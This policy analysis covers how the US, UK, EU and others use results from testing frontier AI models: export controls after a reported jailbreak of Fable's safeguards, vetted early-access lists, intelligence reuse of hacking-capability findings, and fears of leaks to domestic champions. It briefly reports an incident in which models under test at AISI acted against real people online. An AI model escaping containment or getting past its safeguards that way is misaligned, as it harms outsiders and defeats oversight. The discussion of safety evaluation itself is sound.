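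The government's supporters saw a much more serious problem. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A source who knew the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and had dismissed the finding as isolated. An official said other companies' models were not a national security threat because none surpassed the standard set by Mythos.

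Both sides could be right about the facts. Anthropic was judging what Fable had produced, which other models could match. Officials were also judging the more powerful abilities behind Fable's safeguards, and a small gap in those safeguards might lead to a larger one. Anthropic's comparison with other models can't rule that out, though it is less likely given that Anthropic's testers found no universal jailbreak.

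Kessler denied that a phone call had led to the order. He said the government had made its own assessment of the dangers of letting the model spread, and he referred questions about such assessments to CAISI. But Lutnick's letter came only a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent, which left little time for new tests, so officials may have relied on what they learned before the launch. Two Republican and two Democratic House members asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations and the names of the people who had prepared them (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

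Officials were already worried before Amazon's report. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations that Anthropic wanted to give access to Mythos, but the company later added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecoms company, of having ties to China. The NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, according to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) also lists unauthorised Chinese access among the reported concerns. Amazon's finding may therefore have affected the timing more than the outcome. Some observers suspected retaliation because of Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon, but nobody has shown that this was the reason.

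### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) by the law firm Mayer Brown. The first is a law that lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation for exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The firm accepted that Mythos's reported hacking skills gave the second ground some factual basis, but knew of no precedent for using that ground to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

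A more basic doubt is whether Anthropic was exporting anything. A foreign customer sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

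Commerce could reply that rivals can copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers, so access amounts to releasing the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this distillation argument weak. The deemed-export rule already excludes software in the form that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct the source code from it. If the argument succeeded, black-box testing by a foreign government would also be an export, and AISI's foreign staff would need permission to query an American model.

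Courts have not settled whether the order exceeded the government's legal powers. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that it did. The company dropped the case once foreign users regained access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No ruling from the case therefore prevents Commerce from sending a similar letter to another developer.

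### GPT-5.6 and the choice of early users

OpenAI began showing officials GPT-5.6 before the order against Anthropic. In late June, two White House offices, one led by the national cyber director and the other responsible for science and technology policy, asked the company to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. A source said officials had intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities.

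In OpenAI's case, unlike Anthropic's, officials acted on what the developer had shown them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) confirms that the company previewed the model's capabilities to the government and then limited the launch at the government's request. Officials needed no export order or other public legal instrument because OpenAI agreed.

The limited release began on 26 June. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent officials the names of customers and the government gave feedback. The Decoder reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". Altman objected to these approvals more than to the testing, writing in a post quoted by teiss, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

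CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI launched publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch. Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a green light, but a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

In July, CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI would need government approval for their lists of partners who get early access to their most powerful hacking models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* summarises the report, which linked the change to Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for information about software flaws. The White House again described participation as voluntary. But officials were evidently doing more than receiving lists, since the withheld messages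 that told developers which partners could have a covered model began on 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited launch and the partial return of Mythos 5.

That lets officials influence competition between the developers' customers. If two security companies want Heron and only one gets it on 1 March, that company has a month to find flaws and sell fixes before the other can start. Critics quoted by Roytburg and Nolan warned that without published criteria or a right of appeal, the government could discriminate between companies. In early August, Fortune (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry still did not know the thresholds or who was on the list of trusted partners.

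### CAISI's findings and restrictions on Chinese models

Officials have openly used CAISI's DeepSeek reports to warn buyers and promote American companies. It is less clear whether any CAISI evaluation of a Chinese model has led to a purchasing ban or trade restriction, but some restrictions came too early to have resulted from one. The US Navy and the state of Texas barred DeepSeek from official use in January 2025, eight months before CAISI published its first evaluation of the company's models. Also in January 2025, BIS added Z.ai, then called Zhipu, to the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply.

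As of mid-July 2026, BIS had not added anyone to that list since October 2025, its longest gap since 2008, according to a research centre's figures reported by S&P Global. CAISI published its evaluations of Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro during that gap, so neither evaluation had led to a listing by then.

A listing would also be a poor response to most of CAISI's findings. It restricts Americans from selling things like chips to a Chinese developer, but doesn't stop an American company from downloading the developer's model. CAISI's finding that agents built on a DeepSeek model were easy to hijack would be a better reason to ban government purchases of the model than to list the developer. If an agency announced such a ban the month after CAISI published the finding, the timing alone wouldn't prove that the finding led to the ban. Officials would have to cite the evaluation, or records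 would have to show that they had relied on it.

Restricting American models could help Chinese ones, as five Democratic senators argued in a letter on 3 August (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). They noted that the share price of a Chinese developer on the Entity List roughly doubled after Anthropic's models went offline. Other news could have contributed to that rise, but a company that lost access to its main model for 18 days has an obvious reason to keep a downloaded one in reserve.

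### Whether developers will share less

A developer that expects officials to use its disclosures against it has a reason to disclose less. After the June order, the newsletter scenarica gave a 35% chance that Congress would do nothing and developers would cut back on voluntary safety disclosures. That figure is a guess, but a simple calculation shows why a company might disclose less.

Suppose Larkfield earns $2 million a day from Heron, and a week after launch its engineers find a weak point in Heron's safeguards that they can fix quietly. If they tell officials, there is a 20% chance of an 18-day suspension, so the expected cost is 0.2 × 18 × $2 million, or $7.2 million. If they say nothing, there is a 10% chance that an outsider finds the flaw first and reports it, and then a 50% chance of the same suspension, so the expected cost is $1.8 million.

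Anthropic publicly responded to the order by promising the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, staff to work with the testers, and computing power for government research. But it made these promises under the threat of renewed controls. Such pressure can get the government access to a model without making engineers candid about its weaknesses. A developer could keep every formal promise while its staff became more careful about what they wrote down or said in meetings, and outsiders would probably not notice.

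Refusing to take part could harm a company more than taking part. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the process in Trump's executive order. OpenAI cooperated and had to wait 13 days for a full launch, while Anthropic lost two models for 18 days after people had begun using them. However, Anthropic had also given officials notice and let them test Fable's safeguards before the launch, and neither step prevented the loss.

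Outside researchers have incentives too. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon's employees joked that their company had "snitched" on Anthropic. Another partner might hesitate to report a flaw to officials, while a competitor might be more eager to. Rasser (2026) complained in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government had acted on a competitor's private report without independent validation. A company with early access to a rival's model could do real harm to the rival by reporting a flaw, even if it honestly believed that the flaw was serious.

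But governments test models so that they can act on what they find. If testers discovered that Heron could help almost anyone shut down a hospital's network, staying silent to keep Larkfield talking to them would make little sense. Some developers accept this. Shortly before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block models that independent assessors find unacceptably risky. He also wanted protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

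The disagreement is therefore largely about which findings should lead to which restrictions. The senators asked for published criteria, a chance for companies to present technical evidence and a way to appeal. The framework presented to developers the next day did not clearly define a national security risk, people briefed on it told Axios. A cautious developer might assume that any weakness it mentions could keep its model off the market.

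Anthropic has proposed scoring a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find the jailbreak. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models was right, Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure. Anthropic is drafting the system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The system may someday be used to judge these partners' own models, so the government would need to check the scores independently.

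Rasser proposed a scale of responses, run by an agency with its own legal authority. Its staff would check an urgent claim within 72 hours and issue a written decision within 30 days, and any order would lapse if they missed the deadline. A narrow jailbreak might require only a fix and some monitoring, while the agency would reserve temporary restrictions for dangerous abilities with safeguards that people could get past. Larkfield's weak point would probably count as a narrow jailbreak. If the company could rely on that, the risk of suspension after reporting it might drop from 20% to 2%, and the expected cost from $7.2 million to $720,000, which would make telling officials cheaper than keeping quiet.

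## How findings reach intelligence agencies and allied governments

The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were a visible use of a finding about a model. Intelligence agencies can use findings secretly, to protect their own country's systems or to break into another's. In the United States, the NSA has a leading role in the testing. In Britain, AISI belongs to a civilian department but works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. These links are public, but so far it is only a fear that an agency might use a developer's test results in an operation or that an ally might leak them.

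### What a hacking test tells an intelligence agency

The earlier figure was for a model that breaks into a typical company network in six attempts out of ten, at about $30 an attempt. If each attempt has the same chance of success, a successful break-in costs $30 / 0.6, or $50, on average. An agency that wanted to get into 300 such networks could expect to spend about $15,000. At $4,000 per network, a human team would cost $1.2 million.

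Knowing the cost of an attack also helps defenders. When an attack costs $4,000, a small hospital supplier whose files are worth $500 to a criminal is hardly worth attacking, but it becomes worth attacking if the cost drops to $50. An agency that knows the cost has dropped can warn such companies before the attacks start.

The transcripts add detail about methods, but less about real targets. AISI's "The Last Ones" is a simulated network, so a model that completes it has shown skill without finding a vulnerability in any particular company's systems. If testers run a model on real software, its transcripts could contain unpatched vulnerabilities, which are valuable to both attackers and defenders.

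Executive Order 14409 directs agencies to assess how advanced models might serve both defensive and offensive cyber operations, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Test results also help an agency judge what hostile states could do. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which anyone can download, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. If the newer gap holds, an ability that AISI sees in a closed American model in April could be available to any government between August and November.

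### The NSA as tester and user

The NSA collects foreign communications and protects American military and classified networks. According to eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models*, the agency's director uses the classified benchmarks to decide which models count as covered, and officials from the White House, CISA and the Pentagon take part in the decision. Some of the test findings therefore probably reach the military too.

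According to the Congressional Research Service, the agency also helps run the clearinghouse for software flaws that the order created. If Heron found a serious flaw in widely used email software, a report meant to get the flaw fixed could pass through the agency, which might prefer to exploit it.

The NSA was using Mythos before it had any role under the order, according to The Decoder's *White House briefed Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI on plans*. In August, its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but didn't name the companies taking part in the voluntary programme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). An agency that already has a model for its own work can learn what the model can do without a test report. Testing mainly gives it early access, a version with fewer safeguards and a comparison with other companies' models.

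Foreign developers have a further reason to hesitate before giving a model to an American signals intelligence agency. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, warns that doing so could raise national security concerns in a developer's home country. A French company, for example, might have to explain to its own government why the NSA knew its model's weaknesses first. The firm also predicts that this could divide American and foreign developers.

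### AISI and the British agencies

When the British government renamed AISI in February 2025, it said the institute would work with the national security community and build on the NCSC's expertise. Some AISI jobs require Developed Vetting, so the institute can exchange classified findings with GCHQ. The government hasn't said how much the institute passes on, or whether GCHQ sees whole transcripts.

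On 15 April 2026, eight days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the technology secretary and the security minister warned business leaders that AI models were becoming able to do hacking work that once needed rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis, *AI cyber threats*, 2026). The ministers cited AISI's finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model, according to Wiggin's *Government publishes open letter to businesses*. Quinn reported that they also said AISI's tests showed hacking ability doubling every four months. The institute's February estimate was 4.7 months. The head of the NCSC published his own warning in the Financial Times at the same time, according to Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026).

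The results of a British test of a restricted American model became national security advice in eight days. They were disclosed deliberately, for defence, and Anthropic had already advertised the model's hacking ability. The same finding would have been just as available to GCHQ's offensive staff, who would have had no reason to make it public.

The heads of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ reportedly warned ministers about hostile states and terrorists using AI to attack sensitive infrastructure (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). Butcher doesn't say whether the warning drew on AISI's results.

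### What limits reuse

The American framework is unpublished, so nobody outside the process can check whether the NSA is allowed to use a finding from a safety test in an operation.

Both countries have published rules for one kind of finding, unknown software flaws. Under a process the White House published in 2017, American agencies weigh whether to tell the software's maker about a flaw or keep it for intelligence work, and the rules favour disclosure in most cases. GCHQ described a similar process in 2018. These rules would cover the flaw that Heron found in the email software, but not Heron's success rate or a clever order of steps that an analyst copied from its transcripts.

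Britain's Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 lets a person give information to the intelligence services for their work without breaching a duty of confidence. If AISI had promised Larkfield to keep Heron's transcripts secret, that promise wouldn't by itself bar an official from giving them to GCHQ.

### How the institutes share results

The American and British institutes agreed in April 2024 to share information about models' abilities and risks, within the limits of national law and their contracts. That August, when NIST announced its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, it said it would work closely with the British institute to give the companies feedback. Both companies therefore knew when they signed that the institutes would work together.

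Two joint tests followed before the end of the year, on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The institutes ran separate tests on each model before its release and published the results together. Both institutes are also named on the July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The assessment gives an average score for leading American models, so each institute knew at least that average, but it is unclear whether each also saw the other's individual scores.

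Developers have consented to some of this sharing by dealing with both institutes. In accounts published in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic describe giving material directly to CAISI and AISI. A company that deals with both can decide what each institute gets. If it gives its classifier scores only to CAISI, it would want to know whether CAISI may pass them on. The full agreements are not public.

Governments seem to share testing methods with other countries more than they share results. About ten other countries have set up bodies similar to AISI, and several use Inspect, AISI's free testing software, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). After AISI evaluated Mythos Preview, technology secretary Liz Kendall said many countries wanted to learn from its work. Britain planned to publish advice on evaluating models at a meeting of the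 institutes in July, according to *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (Reuters, 2026). Canada could use such advice to test Heron without seeing AISI's transcripts, but only if Larkfield gave it access.

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, got access to Mythos 5 after a three-month delay, and both Anthropic and the US government had restricted access before then, according to Tweakers' *Europese cyberwaakhond kan Mythos 5 na maanden vertraging testen*.

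### The request to test American models first

A minister said in Lords proceedings on 16 June 2026 that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release. But Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without an AISI test, saying that the model was only available to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to expand access to domestic and international partners.

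Politico reported on 24 September that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American officials test new models before AISI did. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Kelly noted that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days before the report. AISI could presumably test those models as a customer from then on, but with the ordinary safeguards switched on.

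The stated aim was to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Suppose American officials get Heron on 30 January and AISI gets it on 20 February. If Heron can find the flaw in the email software, American defenders have three weeks to fix or shield their systems before a British tester could use Heron to find it. British users of that software stay exposed in the meantime, though only to people who have Heron or find the flaw some other way. The NSA could also exploit the flaw abroad during those weeks, but no official gave that as a reason.

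A senior official told Politico that the request was made "because they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The claim about the policy is hard to check. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September, and it also had early access to Mythos and Fable. All three cases fit the policy only if American testers had already finished.

It is also unclear whether the request explains why Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1. Butcher writes that the White House's instruction prompted the restriction, but Anthropic launched the model more than three weeks before Politico's story. Either the request was older than the story or the company had another reason. Anthropic's remark about working with the US government makes the first explanation more likely. In September, IT Pro reported fears of a growing "protectionist" trend among American developers.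 That would make the companies responsible, but they may only have been doing what officials wanted.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision. Developers could now give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher credits lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and says the reversal restored access to unreleased models from Google DeepMind and the other two companies.

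The interruption lasted 17 days, counting from Politico's report. It could happen again because AISI cannot legally compel companies to share their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that changing this would take legislation. The reversal also did not settle Conner's question of whether the American framework bars such sharing.

### No public allegation of a British leak

None of the officials quoted in these reports accused AISI of leaking a developer's secrets. The White House's stated reason was about who should go first. That implies some concern about knowledge spreading before American systems are ready, but the same concern would apply to any ally, however careful.

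The AI Security Institute (AISI) had a serious security failure in July, when models under test acted against real people on the internet. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that the incident caused no real-world harm and that the institute has since improved its test environments and monitoring. A sceptical American official could have cited the incident as a reason for delay, though none is known to have done so, and it involved a failure to contain a model rather than the theft of information about one.

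A foreign spy might target an AI company instead of AISI. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, said in October that AI companies' own security would not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models, according to Butcher. Someone who stole Heron's weights from Larkfield could run every test that AISI had run, and many more. Irving used to work for the institute, so he may be inclined to see more risk at the companies. But his point weakens the case for withholding models from AISI to keep them from hostile states.

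### Findings that come from developers

Intelligence agencies also learn about dangerous abilities without government testing. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*. The agency also wanted any further work limited to a small team that coordinated with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses in encryption that their models had found.

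Such weaknesses could help the NSA read foreign messages and help foreign governments read American ones, so the agency had reasons to want the findings and to want them kept secret. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks.

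In this case the developers made the discoveries and chose to report them, so stricter rules for testers would not have kept the findings from the NSA. Such findings may also not stay secret for long. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, arguing that no one can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

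## The fear that testers help their country's own AI companies

A government that tests foreign models may also have a domestic AI company that it funds, partly owns or favours as a national asset. Foreign developers fear that officials will pass that company what they learn from testing its rivals. No public account describes this happening with an AI test.

Suppose AISI tests Heron before its launch, and a British government fund owns a tenth of Alderbrook, a start-up that sells automated hacking tests to companies. The testers notice that Heron does much better on long break-ins when it keeps a written list of the routes it has tried. One mentions this to a colleague at the fund, who tells Alderbrook's founder. Alderbrook adds such a list to its product a month before Larkfield can sell Heron.

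The fear rests on an argument with four steps:

1. The government learns something useful about a foreign developer's model.
2. It has a domestic company that it wants to help.
3. A channel carries the knowledge from the testers to that company.
4. The company can use what arrives.

If any step fails, the foreign developer loses nothing to the champion. As an invented example, suppose the chances of the four steps are 80%, 90%, 5% and 30%, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened. The chance that all four happen is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.3, or about 1%. If the testers and the fund's investors shared an office and the chance of a channel rose from 5% to 50%, the total would be about 11%. A government can change the chance of a channel much more easily than it can change the other three.

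### What the government learns

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) argued that leaked test results could lead competitors to try research they would not otherwise have thought promising. It considered pre-release test results too sensitive to share by default with other countries' institutes, partly because they might reach "economic competitors". It gave no example of such a leak.

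Developers don't tell AISI's testers how the leading models are trained, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). So the testers could tell Alderbrook how Heron approaches a break-in or which of its filters fail, but probably not how Larkfield built it. AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies, which makes it harder for outsiders to see who benefits.

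The European Union could learn much more. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand access to a model's source code, its weights and the computers that run it, if the evaluation calls for them. The rules took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can also make a developer switch off logging of the evaluators' access if this is necessary to keep the evaluation confidential. Without those logs, the developer would find it harder to notice if an evaluator was asking questions that would help a rival company more than the regulator.

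### Five institutional set-ups

The table compares the arrangements in late 2026.

| Place | Main testers | Companies the government backs | Where testing and promotion meet | Access to foreign closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | AISI | Start-ups, through the Sovereign AI Fund | Cabinet Office | Early access, if developers agree |
| European Union | AI Office | European developers in general | AI Office | Can demand it |
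| France | INESIA, a network of public bodies | Mistral | Economy ministry | Only if developers agree |
| China | Several laboratories and state institutes | Many domestic developers | Laboratories that also build models | Very little |
| United States | CAISI and the NSA | Several developers, mainly through contracts | Commerce Department | Only if developers agree |

Britain has been the most open about wanting national AI champions. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, which the entrepreneur Matt Clifford wrote in January 2025, recommended using "all the levers of the state" to create them. Clifford compared the task to the work of MITI, the ministry that guided Japanese industry after the Second World War. He also proposed a new unit, UK Sovereign AI, to invest in companies and help them work closely with the national security community.

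The UK government set up its Sovereign AI Unit in 2025 within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to the OECD's *UK Sovereign AI Unit* (2026). AISI was part of the same department. In February 2025 the government announced AISI's new name and a partnership between Sovereign AI and Anthropic in the same press release. One of the unit's first partners was therefore a foreign developer whose models AISI tested, so the unit had reasons both to want Anthropic's secrets and to protect them.

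Sovereign AI became a £500 million venture fund in April 2026. Some of its staff would come from AISI, according to ITPro's *UK government targets 'sovereign AI' gains*, and its chair, James Wise, would remain a partner at Balderton, a private venture capital firm. TechRound's *UK government launch sovereign AI unit* names four officials from AISI and the department who were involved. This documented link between a tester and an investor in AI companies is the closest thing to a channel in any of the five places. But neither article reports that these officials had tested models or seen a developer's secrets, and an administrator who changed jobs might know nothing that Alderbrook could use.

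The government broke up the department in July 2026. AISI and responsibility for AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports that the business department and the Cabinet Office now share governance of the fund. The reorganisation therefore only partly separated testing from investment.

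AISI and the fund also share a minister, Kanishka Narayan. In October he reportedly lobbied Washington to restore AISI's early access to American models. In November, in the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund* (2026), he welcomed the fund's investment in Agon, a defence company building a simulated battlefield for training and testing AI. Nothing suggests that he passed anything from AISI to Agon, but he has good reasons to care about both.

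Britain has rules on conflicts of interest, but they deal with private gain. Ian Hogarth, the investor the UK government chose to chair what became AISI, has had an agreement with the government since June 2023 that limits the investments he can hold. The managing partner of the Sovereign AI fund stays out of decisions that affect her own interests, according to its *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026). Neither safeguard would cover the tester who told a colleague about Heron's list, since he owns no shares in Alderbrook and may believe he is serving his country.

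The EU's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models and also helps European companies develop and adopt AI. It is part of the Commission, which can fine an American developer for breaking those rules. The office's promotion work covers many companies, though, and the EU has no fund like the British one that operates alongside British testers and invests in a few start-ups for a return.

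Mistral is France's obvious national champion in AI, and the state investment bank, Bpifrance, has invested in it. INESIA, the national institute for evaluating AI, connects existing public bodies, including the cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria. It is steered jointly by the prime minister's national security secretariat and the economy ministry's directorate for enterprises, which also promotes French industry. Officials with a reason to help Mistral therefore have a say in what INESIA does. But INESIA can't compel an American developer to hand over a model, and without early access it would know little about a closed model that Mistral couldn't find out as a customer.

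Several Chinese organizations both build and evaluate AI models. The Shanghai AI Laboratory develops the InternLM models and runs OpenCompass, a platform that ranks models from many developers. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence also does both. Each belongs to the association that represents China among the world's AI safety institutes, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) has studied. An evaluator that builds models could use what it learned in its own work, without passing it to another company. But OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their closed models in China or send them to Chinese laboratories before release, so other Chinese companies have the most to fear from this arrangement.

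### Foreign developers and American testers

The Commerce Department's job includes promoting American business. When it renamed CAISI in 2025, it also told the centre to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The government has also held a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel since August 2025. Its direct ties to AI developers are largely contracts. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

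These ties don't mean the government favours every American developer. California Insider's *Google, Microsoft, xAI Will Allow Government to Vet New AI Models* reports that the administration later moved to ban Anthropic from federal business. An official who wanted to help a favoured company might therefore pass it an American rival's test results as readily as a foreign rival's.

Chinese developers that publish their weights have few secrets to lose to CAISI, but they have more to fear from how officials use the results. The State and Commerce departments also tested Chinese models for ideological bias, according to The Standard's *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows*. One official said the State Department might publish its findings to warn about the models. Publishing them could help American companies win customers without giving those companies any technical knowledge.

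A French or British developer with an unreleased closed model would have the most reason to fear that US testers would help American companies. If it asked whether the model counted as covered under Executive Order 14409, it would be showing the model to a government that buys from its competitors. No foreign developer is publicly known to have done this.

### The expert-panel precedent

An older trade dispute concerned a way that secrets could leak without a disloyal official. In 2018 the US Trade Representative reported on China's treatment of foreign technology under Section 301 of American trade law, which covers unfair foreign practices. One complaint was about the expert panels that reviewed applications for licences and approvals. To sell a product in China, a foreign company might have to explain its technology to outside specialists, some of whom could have ties to its Chinese competitors.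 The Trade Representative's November update included a press account of Chinese officials filling panels with experts who might pass secrets on, according to FreightWaves' *USTR*. This does not establish how often experts did so.

China denied that it forced foreign companies to transfer technology, and its Ministry of Commerce called the American investigation irresponsible and not objective. Even moderate observers thought the American report lacked verifiable evidence and chose its examples selectively, according to the South China Morning Post's *Why the US-China dispute is about so much more*. Rouse, an intellectual property consultancy that works on such deals, objected in *Crops and weeds together make a scraggy field* that the report's account of approvals and expert panels didn't match most of the deals it had handled, though it accepted that a minority required extra review.

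In its January 2020 trade agreement with the United States, China promised to keep outside experts who competed with an applicant from seeing the applicant's confidential information. China did not admit to any leaks by making this promise, but both governments evidently thought the risk was serious enough to need a rule.

The EU also plans to have outside experts carry out evaluations on the Commission's behalf. The Commission can appoint them directly from a scientific panel of 60 specialists, whose selection it announced on 1 June, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts* (2026). The Commission has the same problem as a licensing panel, because many people who understand frontier models have worked for or advised a company that builds them.

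CCIA Europe (2026), an association of technology companies, raised this problem in April in its comments on the draft rules. It said that developers might know of an expert's "potential ties to competitors" that the Commission had missed, and asked for a formal right to object. It also warned that a single expert could evaluate several competing companies and leak trade secrets by accident, though it cited no leak. The association speaks for companies that the Commission may investigate, and its other requests included less access and more time to respond.

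The final rules met some of these objections. The Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers or staff with a developer, and must look at the expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests. A developer can raise concerns about an expert's independence, but the Commission decides how to respond, and such a complaint leads to the expert's dismissal only if the proof is unequivocal.

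A professor whose consulting contract with Mistral ended 18 months before an evaluation of Heron might pass this check, although the Commission can look further back. The rules also allow one expert to evaluate competing developers. The Commission must consider an expert's earlier appointments, but they don't automatically disqualify the expert.

### Who else has raised the fear

American business groups have made similar complaints about European transparency rules. Jordan Heiber of the US Chamber of Commerce warned that a draft of the EU's code of practice could force companies to disclose trade secrets to competitors, including Chinese ones. He also worried that hackers could reach the sensitive data the AI Office would hold. The Chamber represents companies that want lighter obligations, so it has a reason to stress these dangers, but they may still be real. When Politico asked how the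 European Commission would protect a model like Mythos, a spokesperson promised the necessary precautions without describing any, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*.

Washington may distrust AISI for a different reason, which is concern about foreign control. After Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without an AISI test, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that a British-led network of institutes could then look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. McBride did not accuse AISI of helping a British company.

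### Whether a champion could use the knowledge

Alderbrook could copy Heron's written list in an afternoon. Most findings would be harder to use, because a domestic AI company also needs engineers, data and computing power to apply them.

The British fund invests £1 million to £10 million in a company and offers up to a million chip-hours on government graphics chips, equivalent to running 1,000 chips for about six weeks, according to Sovereign AI's *Backing British AI Startups*. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, its 2024 model, so the full British offer would cover just over a third of that training. A start-up that learned exactly how Larkfield trained Heron still couldn't repeat the work with the fund's help alone.

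Smaller hints could be worth a lot to a company of that size. Suppose Alderbrook has two training methods to choose from, only one of which works, and each costs £4 million to try. Without a hint, it has a 50% chance of trying the wrong one first and wasting £4 million. A reliable hint is therefore worth £2 million on average, a fifth of the fund's largest investment.

Mistral is better placed than most start-ups but lags far behind American developers in models and capital, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Semafor's *Japan, EU seek out AI models for cyber defense* reported that Mistral was discussing a cybersecurity model similar to Mythos with European banks in the spring. Knowing where Mythos failed would have helped Mistral decide what to build and how to sell it. But Anthropic had refused EU regulators access to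 Mythos, so they had no test results they could have given Mistral.

Mistral depends heavily on American technology giants for hardware, infrastructure and platforms, according to research by the Dutch non-profit SOMO reported in Armangau (2025), *Brussels AI ambitions risk fuelling Big Tech dominance, watchdog warns*. If an American developer's secret leaked to Mistral, some of the benefit could therefore go to that developer's American competitors rather than to Europe.

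### Easier ways to learn from a rival

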